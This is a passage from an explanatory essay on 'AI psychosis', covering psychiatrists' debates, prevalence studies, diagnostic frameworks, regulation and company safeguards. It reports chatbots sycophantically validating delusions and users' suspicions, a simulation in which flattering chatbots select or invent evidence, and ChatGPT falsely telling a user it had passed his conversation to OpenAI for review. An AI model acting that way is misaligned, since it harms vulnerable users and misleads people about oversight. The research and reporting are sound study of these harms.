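Sarma is more doubtful than Østergaard. He gave López González three possibilities, without ranking them. Heavy chatbot use might be a symptom of psychosis. It might hasten or worsen an illness that was coming anyway. Or it might bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, as lack of sleep and some drugs can. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (autumn 2026), he called it "unlikely" that a chatbot would trigger psychosis in someone with no risk factors or underlying vulnerability, "but we don't know for sure". The article's subheading, "Probably not", is a broader answer to the title question than the one he gave.

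Sarma's and Pierre's claims can both be true. Pierre says that psychosis can appear in chatbot users with no history of *psychosis*, whereas Sarma doubts that it appears in people with no *vulnerability*. Ms. A had no history of psychosis but several risk factors, so her case fits both claims. Sarma's claim is much harder to refute, because doctors may notice a vulnerability only after someone falls ill and can then treat the illness as proof that the vulnerability was already there. Unless researchers decide in advance which risk factors count, no case could qualify as AI-induced.

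John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, expected a surge in patients after reading the news reports but did not see one. In *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (Boles, 2026), he says psychiatrists are "just not seeing people come to the hospital saying, 'AI caused this.'" But people in the middle of a delusion usually think they have discovered something, so they would have little reason to blame the chatbot that agreed with them. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that the Vanderbilt clinicians, by contrast, began their study after seeing a rise in patients with AI-related delusions.

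*The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review from August 2026, sets a stricter standard than any of these psychiatrists. It concludes that the existing reports cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis, or even that they exacerbate it. "AI-exacerbated" is a causal claim too, though it can sound more cautious than "AI-induced". A patient with schizophrenia who gets worse during weeks of heavy chatbot use might have got worse anyway. When Pierre said that chatbots probably worsen psychosis more often than they cause it, he was making a clinical judgement that nobody had yet tested.

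### Whether it is a new disorder

Pierre has not proposed a new diagnosis. He and his co-authors thought Ms. A most likely had brief psychotic disorder or manic psychosis, and neither diagnosis refers to chatbots. They also considered a moral panic possible, which could make an old illness look new or a rare one look common, but the patients could still be ill.

Others agree that the illness is old. The commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* calls it "a contemporary presentation of familiar psychopathology", but adds that the technology can more easily collude with the patient. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* uses the popular name only as a description, not as a proposed diagnosis.

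Adrian Preda, a psychiatrist at the University of California, Irvine, and editor-in-chief of *Psychiatric News*, disagrees. In October 2025 he made a preliminary proposal that "AI-induced psychosis" is a distinct syndrome. It combines psychotic symptoms with marked mood changes, poor insight into being ill and changes in behaviour, all centred on an intense relationship with a chatbot. *AI-Induced Psychosis with Dr. Adrian Preda* presents the idea through two synthetic podcast hosts that he generated with Google's NotebookLM. They describe "Brandon", an isolated 42-year-old who is a composite of several real cases. Brandon talks for hours a day to an AI companion he has named Paul. When he says that his neighbours may be watching him, Paul praises his instincts. Brandon eventually believes that Paul is a living consciousness trapped in the computer.

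Preda's most distinctive point is that a companion app may store a passing suspicion, for instance that a colleague is sabotaging the user's work, and treat it as an established fact two days later. Most friends would have forgotten the remark or asked whether it was true. If he is right, starting a new conversation would not necessarily stop the app from reinforcing the suspicion, since the app would still have it in memory.

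This is a plausible mechanism, but it doesn't establish a syndrome. Preda built Brandon from elements he chose, so Brandon isn't evidence that those elements occur together in real patients. Mood changes and poor insight are also common in mania, which leaves the chatbot as the main new feature. Preda stresses that there are no population-level studies. A separate diagnosis would be more useful if these patients differed from others in how their illness developed or in which treatments helped, but so far nobody has shown that they do.

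Substance-induced psychosis is a psychiatric diagnosis based on cause. Doctors consider it when symptoms begin soon after someone takes a drug that can produce them, and they expect recovery once the drug has worn off. An equivalent diagnosis for chatbot use would need evidence that patients recover when they stop. Ms. A's recovery does not show what giving up ChatGPT alone would have done, because her doctors also changed her medication.

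Torous would rather stop asking whether a case is "AI psychosis" and ask what the AI did. With the computer scientist Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux, who has experienced psychosis himself, he proposed four roles:

- As a **catalyst**, the chatbot triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness. Torous considers this the truest form of AI psychosis and "very rare".
- As an **amplifier**, it worsens symptoms in someone with a documented history. His example is a patient who is managing an illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night.
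- As a **co-author**, it develops a story with the user that leads to risky action. In 2021 a British teenager breached Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had reinforced his statement that he was an assassin.
- As an **object**, it is what the delusion is about. Someone developing schizophrenia may decide that a chatbot has supernatural powers, and taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness.

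The catalyst and amplifier roles correspond roughly to Pierre's induced and exacerbated forms. The object role covers a case that Pierre's two forms leave out, in which a chatbot features in the illness without affecting its course. The roles can overlap. Ms. A believed ChatGPT was testing her, which makes it an object, but it had also helped her build the story about her brother.

### How common it is

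In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of the people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* puts the number of weekly users at 800 million, which would mean about 560,000 people showed such signs each week.

The figure is OpenAI's estimate of possible signs of psychosis or mania in conversations. Nobody examined the users, so it is not a count of diagnoses. The same person may be counted in more than one week, so multiplying the figure by 52 would not give a yearly total. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 1 person in 300, so a typical group of 800 million people would include more than two million who have it. Even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mental health, it could still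 receive hundreds of thousands of messages from people with psychosis.

In the Vanderbilt study, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026, Bergson and colleagues searched for words such as "ChatGPT" in the medical notes of people who received mental health care between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two raters read the notes and sorted 73 patients into three groups. In the "AI psychosis" group, chatbot use had worsened the psychosis. In the second group, AI featured in the delusions but the notes recorded no chatbot use. The third group had used AI in neutral ways, such as looking for recipes.

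| | AI psychosis (28 patients) | AI only in the delusion (28) | Neutral use (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median age | 27.5 | 36.5 | 29 |
| First psychotic episode | 17 (61%) | 8 (29%) | 3 (18%) |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 16 (57%) | 22 (79%) | 14 (82%) |
| History of psychiatric medication | 25 (89%) | 24 (86%) | 16 (94%) |

The 28 patients with AI psychosis were about 1 in 7,700 (0.013 per cent) of the 215,712 people who received mental health care. The study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, calls this "an infrequent but real phenomenon". The true rate is probably higher, because a chatbot appears in the notes only if the patient mentions it and the doctor writes it down. The rate among patients with psychosis must also be higher, because most people in mental health care are not psychotic. OpenAI's percentage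 is five times as large and describes ordinary users in a single week, although Bergson and colleagues say their figure "converges" with it.

Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode. This doesn't show that chatbots make healthy people psychotic, because 25 of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication, including at least 14 of those 17. The raters judged the chatbot to be a catalyst in only three cases, an amplifier in 18 and an object in six, and put one case in none of the categories. So at least seven of the first-episode patients were amplifier cases, people whose symptoms were apparently already emerging when the chatbot made them worse. Torous's definition of an amplifier requires a documented history of psychosis, so he might have classified some of them differently.

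Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about the strange things happening to them. That would explain why they turn to chatbots and why a bad answer could do particular harm, but it also means the illness may come before heavy use. Age could also play a part, since psychosis often begins in early adulthood. *AI Psychosis* (2025) cites RAND data showing 22 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 21 use chatbots for mental health advice. But the neutral users were almost as young as the AI psychosis group, and far fewer of them were in a first episode, so age is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

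The study cannot settle whether chatbots make psychosis worse, because the raters used worsening to decide who belonged in the AI psychosis group. They relied on clinicians' or patients' impressions of worsening, as recorded in the notes. All the patients came from one medical centre, and nobody has clinically validated the rating system. Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The model's sycophancy might explain this, but more than half of the study period also fell after the release, and doctors were hearing more about chatbots by then. Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish causation.

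Østergaard's group found a higher rate in Denmark. They searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in a region of about 1.4 million people and identified 38 patients, or about 1 in 1,400, whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health. This is not a rate of psychosis, because the count includes suicidal thoughts and eating disorders as well as delusions. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" but accepts that part of the increase over time probably reflects greater awareness among staff. The researchers do not claim to have shown direct causation.

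Sarma, Pierre and colleagues at UCSF and Stanford have planned a study that would compare patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records. They are inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatric clinics to share their logs. Because the study will include people with depression and other conditions, the researchers can look for patterns specific to psychosis, which was impossible with the logs of 19 users who all showed signs of delusion. Dated messages could also show whether a patient's heavy chatbot use began before or after the first symptoms. Sarma, who has disclosed a relationship with OpenAI, hopes to find markers in the logs that could predict an acute crisis.

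## What Pierre asks of companies, clinicians and users

Pierre has offered advice without waiting for such studies, and most of it follows from his list of risk factors. The list includes long sessions, lost sleep and too much trust in chatbots, so he advises users to log off, sleep and trust chatbots less. Pierre and colleagues presented sleep, "digital detoxes" and better AI literacy (knowing how chatbots work and go wrong) as strategies for researchers to test, and nobody has yet shown that they prevent psychosis.

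### Advice for users, families and clinicians

Pierre told Yang and Young that using a chatbot for hours on end is "probably not a good sign", and that users need to understand that chatbots are not "ultra-reliable". Time away from the chatbot leaves room for friends and relatives. He often recommends a website on how chatbots work by Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, professors at the University of Washington.

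Sleeping more may be the most useful part of this advice for someone like Ms. A, who had lost sleep before both of her episodes. It is worthwhile even if chatbots turn out not to cause psychosis.

Pierre's most detailed advice for families predates ChatGPT. In 2020 he published a guide for people whose relatives believed in QAnon, a conspiracy theory in which Donald Trump is fighting a secret ring of Satanic paedophiles. He told Heavy (2020) that "fence-sitters" may still listen to contrary facts but that "true believers" rarely do, and that ridicule does not help them. He advised relatives to keep in touch, express concern, talk about other things where possible and be a "North Star" for the person. He also suggested motivational interviewing, in which a therapist asks questions that help people notice for themselves how a habit is harming them.

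This advice should suit the family of someone who spends every evening talking to a chatbot and has begun to think it is conscious. But Pierre did not regard QAnon belief as a mental illness, and he had not treated QAnon believers. Patience makes sense when someone may hold a belief for years, but Ms. A was in hospital within hours of the conversation that fed her delusion. A relative who sees sleeplessness, agitation or disorganised speech should seek medical help at once, without waiting for the person to ask for it.

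Pierre and Sarma want clinicians to ask about chatbot use and patients to bring it up themselves, according to UCSF (2026). Sarma said patients sometimes worry about being judged. Routine questions would also help research such as the Vanderbilt study, which relied on doctors' notes.

Sarma's group is developing a questionnaire for this purpose, as he told UCSF Magazine. It borrows questions from screening for gambling and gaming problems, such as whether the person has tried to stop and failed. It adds three possible warning signs:

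- The person can no longer complete tasks without a chatbot.
- The person prefers the chatbot to family and friends.
- The person believes AI over human experts, or thinks that the chatbot has feelings or consciousness.

Sarma says that no single sign is necessarily a problem, but a combination may be. The last sign mixes deification with anthropomorphism, which Pierre distinguishes. If the researchers score the two separately, they could learn which is associated with illness.

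How often a patient uses a chatbot can matter as much as the answers it gives. One of Sarma's colleagues treats a woman with health anxiety who asks ChatGPT about the same ache 20 times a day. Each answer is suitably reassuring, but asking so often could make her anxiety worse.

### Jutla's objection

Jutla objected to the case report's call for AI literacy, starting from his point that a text interface persuades even people who, like Ms. A, know how language models work.

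Jutla adds that companies market text predictors as "AI", a term that evokes characters such as Data from *Star Trek*, and that their chief executives compare the products to PhD-level experts and Nobel Prize winners. The companies profit because a user who treats a chatbot as an oracle will keep using it and buy a subscription. Jutla concludes that deification is a predictable result of design and marketing, which education alone cannot overcome. He therefore thinks talk of AI literacy risks shifting responsibility from companies to users, much as the gambling industry steered research and policy towards problem gamblers and away from its own practices.

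Jutla acknowledged that the case report had also called for regulation and safer products, so the disagreement is partly one of emphasis. Pierre replied that both companies and users need to change. He asked companies to make chatbots less sycophantic, train them to detect signs of mental illness, have them give therapeutic replies when needed, and strengthen warnings and guardrails. He compared chatbots to tobacco and guns, for which he thinks consumers and manufacturers should share responsibility. He had made a similar case to Yang and Young in August 2025, when he suggested warning labels. He also wrote that such industries have often accepted safety measures that cut into profits only after regulation or class-action lawsuits, and he was "not particularly sanguine" that chatbot makers would be different.

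That answers any suggestion that Pierre excuses companies, but he does not address the argument about literacy, since he keeps literacy on his list of remedies without discussing Ms. A's expertise. "Shared responsibility" also does not specify how much each party should do. If the tobacco and gun industries changed mainly because they were forced to, as Pierre says, their history supports Jutla's focus on companies.

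Ms. A's case is weaker evidence than Jutla suggests, though. She was new to chatbots, so she may have known how language models predict text without knowing how readily they agree with people. She was also severely short of sleep, and knowledge of any kind may offer little protection in that state.

The usual warning that chatbots are unreliable may also become less persuasive as they improve, but a model that is excellent at mathematics can still endorse a user's delusion. Warning people that chatbots tend to agree with them may therefore be more useful than warning them about mistakes.

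### Would a warning work?

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested such a warning in a simulation. The simulated user starts out considering two possibilities equally likely, such as vaccines being safe or dangerous. In each of 100 rounds, the user gives an opinion, the chatbot offers a piece of evidence, and the user updates by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to revise a belief.

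The chatbot is sycophantic with probability π, in which case it picks whatever evidence best supports the user's stated opinion, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks a true fact at random. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of π and counted a "catastrophic delusional spiral" whenever the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood.

Users who did not suspect sycophancy almost never spiralled when π was 0, but half of them did when π was 1. Warned users, who estimated the chatbot's sycophancy as they went along, spiralled much less often. When π was between 0.1 and 0.5, they still spiralled significantly more often than users of an impartial chatbot. At higher values of π, they could detect the flattery more easily and spiralled less often.

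Limiting the chatbot to true statements did not solve the problem either, because it could still choose the ones that suited the user. Warned users did worse when the chatbot flattered them with true statements than when it made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to spot.

Literacy helped, as Pierre hopes, but it was not enough even for a perfect reasoner, which supports Jutla. The simulation is a limited model of illness, because its users do not lose sleep or become manic, and being 99 per cent sure of something false is not the same as having a delusion. But Chandra and colleagues point to two real users, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them and kept spiralling anyway.

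### Why companies may not want to fix it

Pierre doubts the companies mainly because many customers like sycophancy. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, users objected that it was less agreeable than the previous model. Pierre told Yang and Young that the quality they missed also puts some people at risk. In his reply to Jutla, he added that AI companies were already struggling to make a profit and that the US administration opposed regulating them. He had made a similar point in 2020, when he told Heavy that getting social media companies to remove profitable misinformation was "a tough sell". He thought lawsuits against people who spread it might do more.

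The backlash shows that some users cared a great deal, but not how many. Some may have missed the old model's warmth more than its agreement with their ideas, and a company could in principle keep the warmth without the agreement. For example, a chatbot could have replied kindly to Ms. A without suggesting that her brother was waiting behind a door. In practice the two may be hard to separate, since Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found in 2025 that training language models to be warm made them more sycophantic.

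### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI has since done some of what Pierre asked. On 3 October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a 65 to 80 per cent reduction in unsatisfactory replies. In tests involving psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, the share of replies that met the company's standards rose from 27 to 92 per cent, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

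The 27 per cent was the earlier GPT-5's score. Users had complained that GPT-5 was not agreeable enough, yet it still handled psychosis badly on these tests, so reducing flattery was evidently not enough. The scores exaggerate how often it failed in ordinary use, because OpenAI built its new mental health tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, as its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains. OpenAI also set the standard and graded the replies automatically. Jutla and colleagues' study in *JAMA Psychiatry* offers no independent check on the update, because they collected ChatGPT's replies in August 2025.

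In September 2026 OpenAI released an open set of tests that it developed with more than 80 mental health experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). The tests cover everyday conversations as well as emergencies, and they may make it easier for outside researchers to check later models.

Detecting a crisis may be easier than responding to one. Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, which had convinced Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages. When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely told him it was passing the conversation to OpenAI for review. People do review some chats, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot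 keep up.

In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature that lets an adult name one friend, relative or carer. The company may alert that person if its automated system and trained reviewers find signs of a serious risk of self-harm. The feature fits Pierre's emphasis on human company, but it would not have helped Ms. A unless she had also talked about harming herself.

Sarma hopes companies will one day be able to use markers in chat logs to decide when to restrict access or alert a child's parents. But in October 2026, Chakarian (2026) reported failures in a system already meant to alert parents, in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. The same month, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that the guardrails of "ChatGPT for Teens" did not work as promised, according to Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe"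 Mess, Testing Finds*.

### Laws and lawsuits

Pierre expects companies to act only under legal pressure, and California now applies some. Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of "companion" chatbots to have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. This reminder is close to Pierre's advice about immersion, but it would not have applied to Ms. A, who was 26, and the required protocol does not cover delusions. General-purpose chatbots also fall outside the rules for medical devices, as Dohnány and colleagues point out.

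In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI for wrongful death. Seven more suits followed in November, alleging psychosis, dependency and suicide, according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues in *The Rise of "AI Psychosis"*. Plaintiffs, like psychiatrists, will have difficulty establishing that a chatbot caused the harm, because many of the people affected had other risk factors. But a product does not usually have to be the only cause of an injury for its maker to be liable. Jutla's view that ChatGPT was unlikely to be the sole cause of Ms. A's delusions would therefore not by itself defeat a claim in a case like hers.

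### The "canary in the coal mine"

Pierre thinks psychosis may be the smaller part of the problem. In *Can AI chatbots validate delusional thinking?* (BMJ, 2025), he called AI-associated psychosis a "canary in the coal mine" for more ordinary false beliefs, including conspiracy theories, science denial and political propaganda. If the comparison holds, whatever harms a few vulnerable users should also affect everyone else, though less severely.

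He developed the idea in a January 2026 interview with the psychiatrist Allen Frances, *Chatbot-Generated Propaganda Threatens Democracy* (Frances, 2026). Pierre said that chatbots can do the work of "troll farms", offices full of people posting under false names, more cheaply and on a much larger scale. Propagandists can use social media data to tailor messages to individuals, or train a chatbot to be biased. He argued that deification also occurs among the general public, and cited a Pew study of people who see an AI summary in Google's search results and do not click through to the sources. That is weak evidence of reverence, since someone who only wants a quick answer would do the same.

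Pierre told Frances that new technologies tend to set off moral panics, and that he did not want to be a "Chicken Little" who exaggerates the danger. He also expected AI to do a lot of good. But he called for regulation and more scrutiny of how companies and governments use AI. Without them he was not "particularly hopeful", and Frances was even more pessimistic.

The canary comparison works better for conspiracy theories than for propaganda. A chatbot may agree with someone who already suspects that vaccines are dangerous, much as one did with Ms. A, and in Chandra's simulation even a perfect reasoner could go wrong this way. But a sycophantic chatbot agrees with whatever each user already thinks, so it would push people in different directions, while a propagandist wants to push them all the same way. Fake accounts also work best when readers take them for people, so deification of a machine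 cannot explain their influence. A less sycophantic ChatGPT might help someone like Ms. A, but it would not stop a government from using a chatbot to write propaganda. In his reply to Jutla, Pierre described that danger as probably much greater than AI-associated psychosis and beyond the control of users or chatbot makers.
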